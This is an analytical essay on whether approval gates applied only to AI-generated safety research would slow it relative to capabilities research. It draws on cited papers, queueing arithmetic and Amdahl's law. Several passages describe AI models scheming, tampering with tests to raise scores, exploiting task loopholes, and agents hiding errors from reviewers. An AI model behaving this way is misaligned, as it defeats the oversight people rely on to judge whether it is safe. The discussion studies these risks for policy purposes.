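# Does requiring approval for AI-generated safety research, but not for capabilities research, slow safety work?

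## The question and the terms it uses

Companies that develop AI now use AI systems to do a large part of their own research, including research on whether those systems are safe. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little help. It can design an experiment, run it and write up the result faster than people can check the write-up, and some of those results will contain errors. One remedy is to require an outsider's approval before anyone uses or publishes an AI-generated result. If the rule covers safety research but exempts capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, it may slow safety work relative to capabilities work. It may also push developers to release their safety findings informally or keep them quiet.

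Suppose an AI agent at a large developer finds a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users, for example by claiming to have run a test that it never ran. A rule requires the developer to send the method to an outside panel, which has a queue and takes two months to review it. In the same week, another agent finds a method that raises the model's scores on coding tests. No rule covers that method, so the developer uses it in the next training run, which starts in three weeks. The new model programs better but deceives as often as the old one. Even if the panel approves the honesty method, it has to wait for the following model. The delay may still be worthwhile if the panel discovers that the method only taught the model to deceive in ways the developer's tests miss.

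An *automated alignment researcher* (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments. The AARs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) do roughly what the first agent in the example does, so the example's agents are less hypothetical than its panel. An AAR writes a program that trains a target model and returns the result. The program may retrain a small part of the network, train on pairs of better and worse answers, or steer the model's internal signals while the model runs. It may also build its own training data. An evaluator then scores the model on test data that the AAR isn't permitted to read, and sends back only aggregate numbers.

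### How much of the research AI already does

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its September 2026 report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, found that by the company's own measure Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that the index has weaknesses because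 developers share no standard method and AI systems help evaluate the AI-generated work.

OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday as of November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of company disclosures from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that human researchers remain in control and that the gain comes largely from their use of AI as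 an assistant.

METR's estimate describes capabilities, while Anthropic's closest figure for safety research is a share of computing power. Raj reports that in one sample week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the AI-driven part. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Anthropic's safety work relies more on AI agents than its other research does, so a rule aimed at AI-generated results would affect a larger fraction of safety work than of other research. One week is weak evidence for this, and Anthropic cautions that compute is a poor measure of safety effort, because some safety research needs a lot of human time and few chips. No outsider has confirmed the split either. METR had planned to verify how much compute went to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, that check was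 dropped partway through the assessment.

### Research, gates and audits

*Safety research* is work whose purpose is to make AI systems do what people intend, or to measure and limit the harm they can do. *Alignment research* is the part of safety research that concerns what the systems try to do. Developing a method to keep a model from deceiving people is alignment research, while testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is safety research but not alignment research. *Capabilities research* is work whose purpose is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply.

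These definitions classify work by its purpose, which an outsider cannot always see. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can serve both safety and capabilities, and a developer could honestly classify it as either. This makes *relabelling* possible, which means describing work as a different kind of research so that a rule does, or does not, apply to it.

A *gate* is a rule that nobody may use or publish a result until someone outside the team that produced it approves. The outsider may work in another department of the same company or sit on an independent panel. The supervisor of an AL4 task also approves its output, but that approval is not a gate because the supervisor directed the work. The *review delay* is the time between submitting a result to a gate and getting a decision, including the wait in the queue. A submission may wait a month for a review that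 takes an afternoon. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate how queues can grow when agents produce the work. Anthropic's staff examine about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, so an incident that raised 5,000 flags would take them a hundred weeks. They check those transcripts for misbehaviour, and judging a research result would probably take longer per item.

A *retrospective audit* is a check made after a result is already in use or published. Nobody has to wait for it, so a flawed result can do damage until the auditor reaches it. Prior approval and retrospective audits can both include the power to stop work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, proposes that independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI assistance, much as a doctoral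 candidate defends a thesis. If they fail, they must pause the work, and any release that depends on it, until they have corrected the failure. The paper calls this a gate, but in the terms used here it is a retrospective audit with the power to halt work, because the auditors check only a sample and the rest of the research carries on.

A *one-sided gate* is an approval requirement that applies to safety research but not to capabilities research. It appears that no government has enacted one and no one has formally proposed one. The closest scheme, from Bodkin and colleagues, covers any contribution to research and development, including both new training recipes and safety experiments. Some proposals would instead place more limits on capabilities research, such as one mentioned by Bodkin and colleagues that would cap the computing power available for it.

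An approval rule that covers safety research but not capabilities research could still arise unintentionally. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety results should stay provisional until they have survived hostile testing by other teams, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. This norm concerns how far to trust a result, and nobody needs permission to proceed. A company or regulator would create a one-sided rule if it turned the norm into an approval requirement and wrote no equivalent for capabilities research. The question therefore concerns choices that drafters of such rules have yet to make about which research needs approval and what must wait for it.

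### Where a gate can attach

An approval requirement can delay an experiment, a publication or a decision. The harm from waiting differs among the three, and so does the easiest way for a developer to avoid the wait.

An *experiment gate* stops an experiment from running until a reviewer approves the plan. The AAR project already produces a document that a reviewer could use. Before an AAR trains anything, it writes a short paper without results, which explains why the failure arises, why the method should help, where the data come from, and which outside models the method uses. But the reviewer would have no evidence of whether the idea works, and every idea would have to wait, including the many that a day's experiment would have refuted. If each of ten experiments depends on the one before and each waits a week for approval, the project loses ten weeks, whereas a single review at the end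 would take one. A developer under such a rule has an incentive to bundle its work into fewer, larger studies and to skip studies whose approval looks doubtful. Publishing informally would not avoid the gate, because the experiment itself needs approval.

Advance checks can be quick when they are automated. Raj reports that an automated monitor on Anthropic's most-used internal platform examines every agent action before it executes, usually within seconds, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. The monitor screens agents' actions in both safety and capabilities work. Judging whether an experiment is well designed is harder, and a panel of people would need far more than seconds to do so.

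A *publication gate* delays only the paper, so the developer can still run the experiment and use what it learns. Under this rule, the honesty method in the opening example would reach the next model on time. The delay affects other developers, who could have adopted the method, and academics, who might have found its flaw. Since the developer loses little from this delay, it has little reason to push for a quick decision. It can also easily avoid asking for one, either through *informal release*, which means publishing a finding as a blog post, note or thread whose claims are too limited to require approval, or through *withholding*, which means keeping a finding inside the company or never running the study that would produce it.

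Developers already withhold information for commercial reasons, even without a publication gate. In the assessment described above, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. To tell whether a publication gate causes withholding, a researcher would first need to know how much the company withheld before the gate existed.

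A *reliance gate* lets the developer run an experiment and publish it, but not rely on the result in a decision about training or releasing a model until a reviewer approves the result. The rule in the opening example is a reliance gate. Pistillo and colleagues list decisions where one might apply, including approving a costly pre-training run (the long first stage of training), deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. People still make these decisions, so a reliance gate would add a condition at a point where work already waits for human approval. Safety results often enter these decisions as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

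The effect of a reliance gate depends on whether the developer can go ahead without the gated result. If a model cannot be released until a reviewer has accepted its safety case, a slow review delays the whole model, including its new coding skills. The developer then wants to submit early and have the panel hire more reviewers. If the model can be released regardless, the easiest course is to drop the honesty method and ship. A two-month review would therefore delay both capabilities and safety under the first rule, but only safety under the second. The effect also depends on which uses of the model the rule covers. Bodkin and colleagues point out that developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and a reliance gate that applied only at public release would not cover those months.

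### Two claims that need different evidence

A one-sided gate requires approval for AI-generated safety research but not for capabilities research. The worry about such gates combines two claims. The *delay claim* is that the gate slows safety research relative to capabilities research. The *disclosure claim* is that developers respond to the gate by releasing safety research informally or withholding it.

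The delay claim is quantitative, and it could be true even if every developer obeyed the rule. Testing it requires knowing how long review delays the work, what share of safety work needs approval, and how fast capabilities research moves in the meantime. It also requires an estimate of the time review saves, since catching a false result could spare a team three months of building on it. The claim is about the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research. An approval requirement might slow safety research in absolute terms without widening the gap between the two, as it would if a release had to wait for the safety case.

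There is reason to take the delay claim seriously before anyone measures it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers in mid-2026 produced eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of that code had become the constraint. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude's working sessions are idle around 80 percent of the time, waiting for human input. A new human approval would add to a process that already spends most of its time waiting for people. But these figures cover the company's work in general, and they cannot show how much an extra wait for safety research alone would change the balance between safety and capabilities work.

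The disclosure claim is about behaviour, so testing it takes evidence rather than arithmetic. The relevant evidence is what the people who run AI companies gain and lose by publishing, how well an outsider could detect an unpublished finding, and how researchers have acted when other rules required approval before publication. Evidence for one claim may even count against the other. A developer that avoids the approval requirement by quietly using its honesty method suffers no review delay, and its next model is as safe as the method makes it. But no outsider has checked whether the method works, and other developers do not learn of it.

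## Reasons to review safety results more strictly than capabilities results

Developers usually learn quickly that a capabilities result is wrong. If the coding method from the opening example does nothing, the new model's test scores don't improve. A useless honesty method is harder to notice, because test scores may rise while the model keeps deceiving its users. The argument for requiring approval only for safety research is that safety results need closer review beforehand, because a safety error may survive until the model can do damage. Developers find and fix most capabilities errors through ordinary use, with little harm done.

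*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of this premise, though it does not call for an approval requirement. Its four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the alignment research for the next. Agents and people gather evidence about the new model and combine it into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the model is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or a single expert's judgement. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

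The paper warns about research that fails while everyone involved believes it succeeded. It assumes that no agent sabotages the work, and it sets aside failures that everyone knows about.

### From a proxy to a false assurance

A developer cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Safety researchers instead measure *proxies*, which are safe to observe and which they hope track the property they care about. Examples include honesty tests and experiments on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Capabilities researchers depend less on proxies, because a benchmark score or a working program is close to what they want. They train a model, score it, change the training and try again.

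Someone must then judge what a proxy result implies about the real model. Bowkis and colleagues classify this judgement as a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*. A fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria. This is often harmless. For example, people reliably spot buses in photographs, though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. A fuzzy task becomes hard to supervise when human judgement of the answers is systematically flawed.

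Suppose researchers train a small model to hide a goal, and an AI agent builds a detector that finds the goal 95 percent of the time. Anyone can recompute that figure, but experts have to judge how well the detector would work on a larger model that may have acquired a hidden goal in ordinary training. When they disagree, they have no known correct answer to check against.

Scientists have sometimes held mistaken views for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, without evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could test their hypotheses, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that tests are less decisive in psychology. They think alignment is worse off than both fields, because a developer could deploy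 a misaligned model before anyone found the mistake in its assessment.

The errors left in AI-generated research tend to be ones reviewers miss, because developers train agents partly on human approval, and that training removes the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model taking it. A reviewer who reads the method and results has little reason to check file names. Agents also produce more work than people do, so reviewers have to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

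### Ten papers with one shared assumption

An assessment can be wrong even when every result in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave. Their example is the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers fails.

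Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each test a scheming model, and each test has a 30 percent chance of missing the scheming. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case every test misses. The chance that all ten miss becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰, or almost exactly 5 percent, which is more than 8,000 times the first figure. An eleventh paper built on the same theory would barely lower it.

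A panel that approved the papers one at a time could be right about all ten and still leave the developer with a badly overconfident estimate. The mistake would be in how the papers were combined, so a reviewer has to examine the assessment itself. That is also difficult, because the papers may share methods, and the agents that wrote them share training data and often weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). A group of papers can also be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. An agent could select a few key papers for the panel, but the panel would then be relying on the agent's opinion of which papers matter.

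### Results that are unsafe to verify

Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on later experiments to expose their errors, as physicists could. Bowkis and colleagues cite Griffin on this point. Griffin's note for colleagues at the institute, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), attributes the difficulty to a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

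Both kinds of AI research face this trade-off, but capabilities researchers have better compromises available. A company that wants a profitable AI can deploy one and measure the profits, at a risk that is mostly financial and legal. Researchers may not be able to tell in advance whether a capabilities idea is good, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores. Alignment researchers cannot deploy a misaligned superintelligence and correct it after a catastrophe. Their safe options, such as rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators, may not track what they care about.

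Griffin adds that comparing the speed of the two fields is imprecise because they have no common unit of progress. The relevant test is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time models reach it. By the same test, requiring approval for safety research does harm if it delays a solution until after someone builds a model at that level.

### How easily someone can check the output

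These problems affect some kinds of safety research much more than others. In a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

He calls the easiest kind "number go up", where success means a better score on a clear metric, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Capabilities researchers have many such metrics, and safety researchers have some. For example, they can measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task, and work to lower the rate.

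*Normal science* is harder to evaluate because no single score settles whether an experiment was good, what its result means or what to try next. But the answers lead to predictions that others can test, and scientists have a fairly strong record of resolving such questions. Carlsmith puts much alignment research and parts of capabilities research in this category.

*Conceptual research* is the hardest kind to evaluate because people can only think and argue about a claim, without seeing the answer afterwards. Examples include philosophy, accounts of how an AI might come to threaten people, and arguments for alignment methods that nobody can yet try. A safety case is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine separate findings into one estimate of risk, which is the step where the ten papers went wrong.

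Safety results are not always harder to check than capabilities results. An approval rule based on how hard results are to check would let through a safety method with good benchmark scores and stop a capabilities plan that rested on an untested argument. Its drafters would also have to keep revising it as more ideas became testable. For instance, researchers once discussed deceptive AI mostly in theory, but they can now test some of those ideas on real models.

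Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research than Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that seemingly well-defined tasks involve many judgement calls. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret the transcript and what to report. Requiring approval for empirical work adds little if later experiments expose bad choices, but if they don't, most safety research is suspect. Carlsmith's view fits current models better, since researchers can rerun tests on them and an undetected flaw is unlikely to be catastrophic. The pessimistic view is stronger for models too capable to test safely, which are also the models for which developers most need the results.

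### Whether a panel would judge any better

The argument for strict review partly undermines itself. If human judgement of alignment research is systematically flawed, a panel of humans shares the flaw. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have approved papers that assumed the aether, and it could not have run the experiment needed to test that assumption. A modern panel cannot safely run the dangerous experiment that would test an alignment method directly, so it would rely on the same proxies as the developer.

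Bowkis and colleagues largely accept this, and list the biases that reviewers share as one source of correlated error. They consider several ways to improve human review, including better selection and training of judges and the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing a summary of the others'. They expect all of these to fall short. They propose instead to train agents that perform hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, either by training them on easier tasks and learning to predict how the skill carries over, or by using *scalable oversight*, which includes breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. Neither approach works well enough yet, partly because existing methods cannot recombine correlated evidence.

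Work on both routes is itself alignment research, so requiring approval for all safety research would delay the remedy. It would also slow Carlsmith's strategy, since he wants agents to do a large amount of empirical alignment research early, partly to test and improve the methods that people will need for evaluating conceptual work. A panel that delayed these studies would also delay methods it will need later.

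Outside reviewers could still help. They have no release date to meet, and careful ones should find some of the errors that are still easy to catch. Their judgement would stay useful for longer if developers never trained agents on their verdicts, because the agents would then be less likely to learn to make mistakes the reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A regulator could put a proposed review panel through this exercise before giving it the power to stop anything.

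### Capabilities errors that nobody sees

AI can mislead capabilities researchers too. Carlsmith notes that models already exploit loopholes in the coding tasks that are central to capabilities research. A developer might also ask an AI for a plan to build more advanced systems and get one tailored to the developer's mistaken beliefs. Errors like these waste time, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

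The more serious problem is a capabilities result that is correct but makes the model less safe. Suppose the coding method rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model learns to write better programs, but it also learns to tamper with the tests when it cannot solve the problem. Its benchmark score goes up, and because the researchers judge the method by that score, they see no error to correct. If only safety research needed approval, the method would go ahead without review, even if it undid everything the honesty method had achieved.

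Griffin grants that automating capabilities research may produce a misaligned system, and claims only that collecting the feedback is not itself dangerous. This is enough to show that capabilities research is easier to automate, but not that its results are safe to leave unreviewed. An assessment of the finished model must cover every change that went into it, so a reviewer who saw only the safety work would lack some of the evidence.

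### Failures that already have benchmarks

The AAR project from the previous section was designed to avoid the worst of these problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites Bowkis and colleagues and argues that its own task is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks fixed in advance measure whether a method works. Each failure had between three and five benchmarks from different sources. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. This result supports the worry about proxies, but it also suggests an easy precaution that needs no panel: scoring methods on several dissimilar benchmarks and keeping another one hidden.

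The same paper acknowledges that this precaution has limits. Its benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. New or rare failures have no benchmark. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test takes far longer than the half hour of training a method received in the study. The researchers expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities in such cases, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

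People still choose or build the benchmarks, and this step requires much of the difficult judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the metrics as well. A flaw in a benchmark spreads to every method that agents optimise against it, so one careful review of a benchmark could prevent more errors than a hundred reviews of the methods it scores. It would also take less time, since agents can try hundreds of methods while a panel considers one.

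### What limits alignment research now

The effect of an approval requirement also depends on what is holding alignment research back. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers limit the research more than the models' intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that more capable models will automatically make alignment research more productive as fast as the risk grows. Some forecasters have used that assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

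If that is right, an approval requirement could hurt or help safety research depending on who does the reviewing. Taking reviewers from existing alignment research groups would use up the capacity that the paper describes as scarce. A government could add capacity by paying for and training new reviewers, but this would take time. Taking reviewers from existing groups seems more likely at the start, because few people can judge this work.

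Reviewers' time may also become more valuable. David Demitri Africa, an AI safety researcher, relays the view that automation will be slower in theoretical computer science than in exploratory machine learning, because it is hard to verify that a theorist has simplified a problem correctly. If so, he expects mathematicians, theorists and senior cognitive scientists to become much more productive. A review panel would compete with research for some of these people. If the forecasters are right about the critical period, a two-month review would also take up a third of a six-month window.

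### Which safety results the argument covers

The argument from missing feedback applies most clearly to an overall assessment that a capable model is safe enough to deploy. It also applies to the judgements behind that assessment: that a result from a small model carries over to a larger one, that a new metric measures what its designer intended, or that a conceptual argument can replace a test nobody can run. A mistake in any of these could produce unjustified confidence, and the developer might discover the mistake only after deployment.

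The risk that people will trust a deceptive model gives much less reason to delay a training method that improves several independent benchmarks than a claim that a model is safe, provided that nobody treats the benchmark scores as proof that the whole model is safe. It gives almost no reason to delay a finding that a model is dangerous, because a false alarm wastes time and may delay a useful product but does not lead anyone to trust a deceptive model. A rule that covered all AI-generated safety research would therefore require approval for warnings as well as reassurances, and most of the reassurances would be too narrow to justify a deployment by themselves.

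Errors in the safety results that most need review cause harm when a developer relies on those results. This favours requiring approval when the developer decides whether to deploy a model, including inside the company. Requiring approval at that point would delay the whole model, so the delay would not fall only on safety work.

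## How a review delay changes the relative pace of safety and capabilities research

Carlsmith distinguishes the *capability frontier*, the most powerful system a developer has built, from the *safety range*, the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. A developer avoids disaster as long as the frontier stays within the range. AI agents that do capabilities research help build better agents, which then raise the frontier faster, and agents that do alignment research can extend the safety range in a similar way. The developer has to make the safety feedback loop run faster than the capability feedback loop, or hold the capability loop back.

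Requiring approval only for safety research adds a wait to the safety research cycle but not to the capabilities cycle. Arithmetic with invented numbers can show when that wait matters a lot and when it hardly matters, but it cannot estimate the delay at a real company.

### Four weeks of review at different research speeds

Suppose that a safety or capabilities result takes eight weeks of work without AI. A panel takes another four weeks to approve each safety result, while capabilities results need no approval. If AI agents make research *s* times as fast, a safety result takes 8/*s* + 4 weeks and a capabilities result takes 8/*s* weeks. The table uses these invented numbers. Its last column covers a looser rule, discussed later, under which only one safety result in ten has to wait.

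| Speed-up from AI (*s*) | Weeks per capabilities result | Weeks per safety result | Ratio of safety to capabilities time | Ratio if one safety result in ten waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 4.08 | 51 | 6 |

Without AI, a safety result takes one and a half times as long as a capabilities result. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a safety result takes six times as long as a capabilities result, even though the review panel works as fast as before.

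This is an instance of *Amdahl's law*, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. The steps that are not sped up limit how fast the whole process can run. If a fraction *p* of the original time is sped up by a factor *s*, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Here two thirds of the twelve weeks is research, so a tenfold speed-up makes safety research only 2.5 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only three times as fast.

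A regulator could easily overlook the problem, because safety research still speeds up in absolute terms. With the tenfold speed-up, a safety team produces about 11 results a year, up from about 4, while a capabilities team goes from 6.5 to 65. To keep the ratio of capabilities results to safety results at 1.5, the panel would have to cut its decision time from four weeks to two working days.

Capabilities research also has slow steps, which reduce the effect of the review delay. Suppose two of the eight weeks are spent waiting for computing power, and agents cannot shorten that wait. At the tenfold speed-up, a capabilities result then takes 2.6 weeks and a safety result 6.6 weeks, a ratio of about 2.5. Even with infinitely fast agents, the ratio would not exceed 3.

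Many of the existing slow steps are human, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the idle time in Claude's sessions as an example of Amdahl's law. Taken literally, the 80 percent figure for idle time means that a session would be only a fifth shorter if Claude did its part instantly.

However, TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* specifies that the figure covers interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that work on their own. The wait also includes time spent waiting for instructions, decisions and feedback, as well as approvals, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* One person may also direct many agents at once. By August 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, employee-directed agents in Anthropic's research organisations worked 19 hours for each hour their human handlers worked. Someone directing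 that many agents will leave most of them waiting at any moment, perhaps without losing much research. The idle time is evidence that human attention is scarce, and it probably slows both safety and capabilities research.

Required outside approval limits a team more strictly than a shortage of its own staff time does. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. A commenter on his post calculated that the cap is double the original output if the other work originally took half the time. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but even under them, a team can reach the cap by moving the hours it saves on coding to its other tasks. A team that needs outside approval can't move those hours to the review, because it isn't allowed to approve its own results.

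### Studies that can continue during the review

Researchers seldom stop work while they wait for a decision. If only a tenth of safety results need approval before the next step can begin, the average wait per result falls from 4 weeks to 0.4, even if the panel still reviews the rest. At the tenfold speed-up, the ratio then drops from 6 back to 1.5, as the last column of the table shows.

The ratio depends on the speed-up multiplied by the share of results that must wait. A rule that seems mild at a tenfold speed-up would therefore become severe at a hundredfold speed-up, where the ratio returns to 6. To prevent this, the drafters would have to keep reducing the share as agents got faster.

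That share depends on whether the work is *parallel*, meaning many people or agents can do it at once, or *serial*, meaning each step needs the one before. A toy example from a debate among alignment researchers assumes that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If dangerously capable AI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange.

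If an approval rule in this example requires a four-week review after each one-year step of a 25-year piece, the 25 reviews add 100 weeks, or nearly two years, and the work finishes too late. A five-year piece with a single review at the end would lose only four weeks.

Faster agents shorten the research but not the reviews. At the tenfold speed-up, twenty safety studies run at the same time take 0.8 weeks without review and 4.8 weeks with it, assuming the panel can review all twenty at once. If each study depends on the previous one, the twenty take 16 weeks without review and 96 weeks with it. Review makes the work take six times as long in both cases, but it adds four weeks when the studies run together and eighty when they run in sequence.

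*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines published estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight. Together, these imply that *effective compute*, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, doubles roughly every 3.7 months. If that trend continued, effective compute would grow by about 19 percent during one four-week review. Over twenty reviews in sequence, which would take eighty weeks, it would grow about thirtyfold. By the time the safety project finished, models would be much more powerful than the ones it was designed to study.

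Much of the safety research that agents do today is parallel. They can test hundreds of training methods on existing models at once, and most of those tests don't depend on one another. Conceptual research is more serial, because researchers may have to replace a mistaken idea before they can see the next problem clearly, so waiting for review slows it most. It is also the hardest to check by experiment, which is why the people who most want review will want it for this work. Their argument is reasonable, since an early mistake in a serial project spoils every later step.

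Two approval rules with the same panel and the same four-week review could have very different effects on the pace of research, depending on whether a team may build on a result before it is approved. Suppose one rule allows this inside the company, on condition that the team discards the later work if the panel rejects the result. At the tenfold speed-up, the team could finish five more studies during the review, though it would lose them if the result were rejected. If the other rule counts any internal follow-up as use of the result, the team has to wait for approval before continuing.

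### When submissions outpace the panel

A fixed four-week review is a generous assumption, because the wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose a panel can decide 10 submissions a week on average. Submissions arrive at random, some take longer to judge than others, and the panel reviews them in order. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average time to a decision is 1/(10 − *a*) weeks, where *a* is the average number of submissions a week. The average is 0.2 weeks with 5 submissions a week, 1 week with 9, and 10 weeks with 9.9. At 10 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

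The wait rises steeply near full capacity because reviewers cannot use idle time in quiet weeks to review submissions that arrive later. When many submissions arrive, a backlog forms that only later quiet weeks can clear, and a nearly full panel has few of those. The ten-week figure is a long-run average that a new panel would take many years to approach, so a panel running at 99 percent of capacity might seem to be keeping up for some time.

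Faster research can overload the review panel. Suppose the panel can review ten results a week, and safety teams submit five a week before agents speed up their work. Doubling research speed would bring submissions to ten a week, the most the panel can review. At the tenfold speed-up, teams would submit fifty a week, and the backlog would grow by forty a week. After a year, 2,080 submissions would be waiting, and a new one would wait four years for review.

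Teams that have to wait for a decision before starting their next study would not build up such a backlog, because they would submit more slowly. The panel's capacity would then limit the pace of the whole field. If the panel made ten decisions a week, safety researchers could get at most ten results approved a week, whether agents doubled their speed or made them a hundred times faster.

Adding reviewers greatly shortens the wait when the panel is only slightly short of capacity. With 9.9 submissions a week, raising capacity from 10 decisions a week to 11 cuts the average wait from ten weeks to less than one. If submissions grew tenfold to 50 a week, the panel would need a capacity of 55 to keep the average wait at 0.2 weeks. That is five and a half times its original capacity, and the extra reviewers would have to come from the few people who can judge the work.

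Lermen roughly estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time get through about a hundred million words a day, so the agents would write about ten thousand times more than they could read. If computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, that ratio will reach about a million in four years. A review panel would have far less to read, because it would see finished papers rather than everything the agents wrote, but it would then depend on the agents' own account of what they did.

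Slow review creates pressure to automate the review itself. Pistillo and colleagues note that once agents do most of the work, each remaining human step holds it back more. In the invented example, cutting the review from four weeks to two shortens the time to a safety result by 17 percent without AI and by 42 percent at the tenfold speed-up. Pistillo and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers end up either approving work they haven't properly examined or passing it to other AI agents, which may share the blind spots of the agents that produced it. Either choice would shorten the delay but weaken the independent check that justified it.

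### Making capabilities research wait too

The relative penalty on safety research disappears if capabilities research has to wait for safety research. Suppose a developer may not begin the next capabilities study until the panel has approved the latest safety result. At the tenfold speed-up, the safety result takes 4.8 weeks and the capabilities study takes 0.8 weeks, so the capabilities team waits four weeks before starting its next study. Both kinds of research then advance one step every 4.8 weeks.

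Safety research is no faster under this rule than under the one-sided gate. The rule closes the gap by making capabilities research six times slower, which is Carlsmith's second option, holding back the capability loop. A developer that adopted the rule alone would complete about 11 capabilities results a year, while an unrestricted rival would complete 65. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's expectation that an early advantage in AI that builds AI could compound into a durable lead, which gives each company a strong reason not to adopt the rule first. A government that imposed the rule on all developers in its jurisdiction would remove part of this problem, though developers elsewhere could still pull ahead.

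A milder version of the rule applies the wait to a model's release. Suppose a new model combines ten capabilities results, which take eight weeks, and the developer then sends one safety assessment to the panel for a four-week review. The model is released after twelve weeks instead of eight, but during the review the safety and capabilities teams each complete five results for the next model. The rule therefore delays customers' access without changing the relative pace of research. It could also hold back the frontier if the developer is not allowed to use the unreleased model in its own research during the review.

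### When slower research gets further

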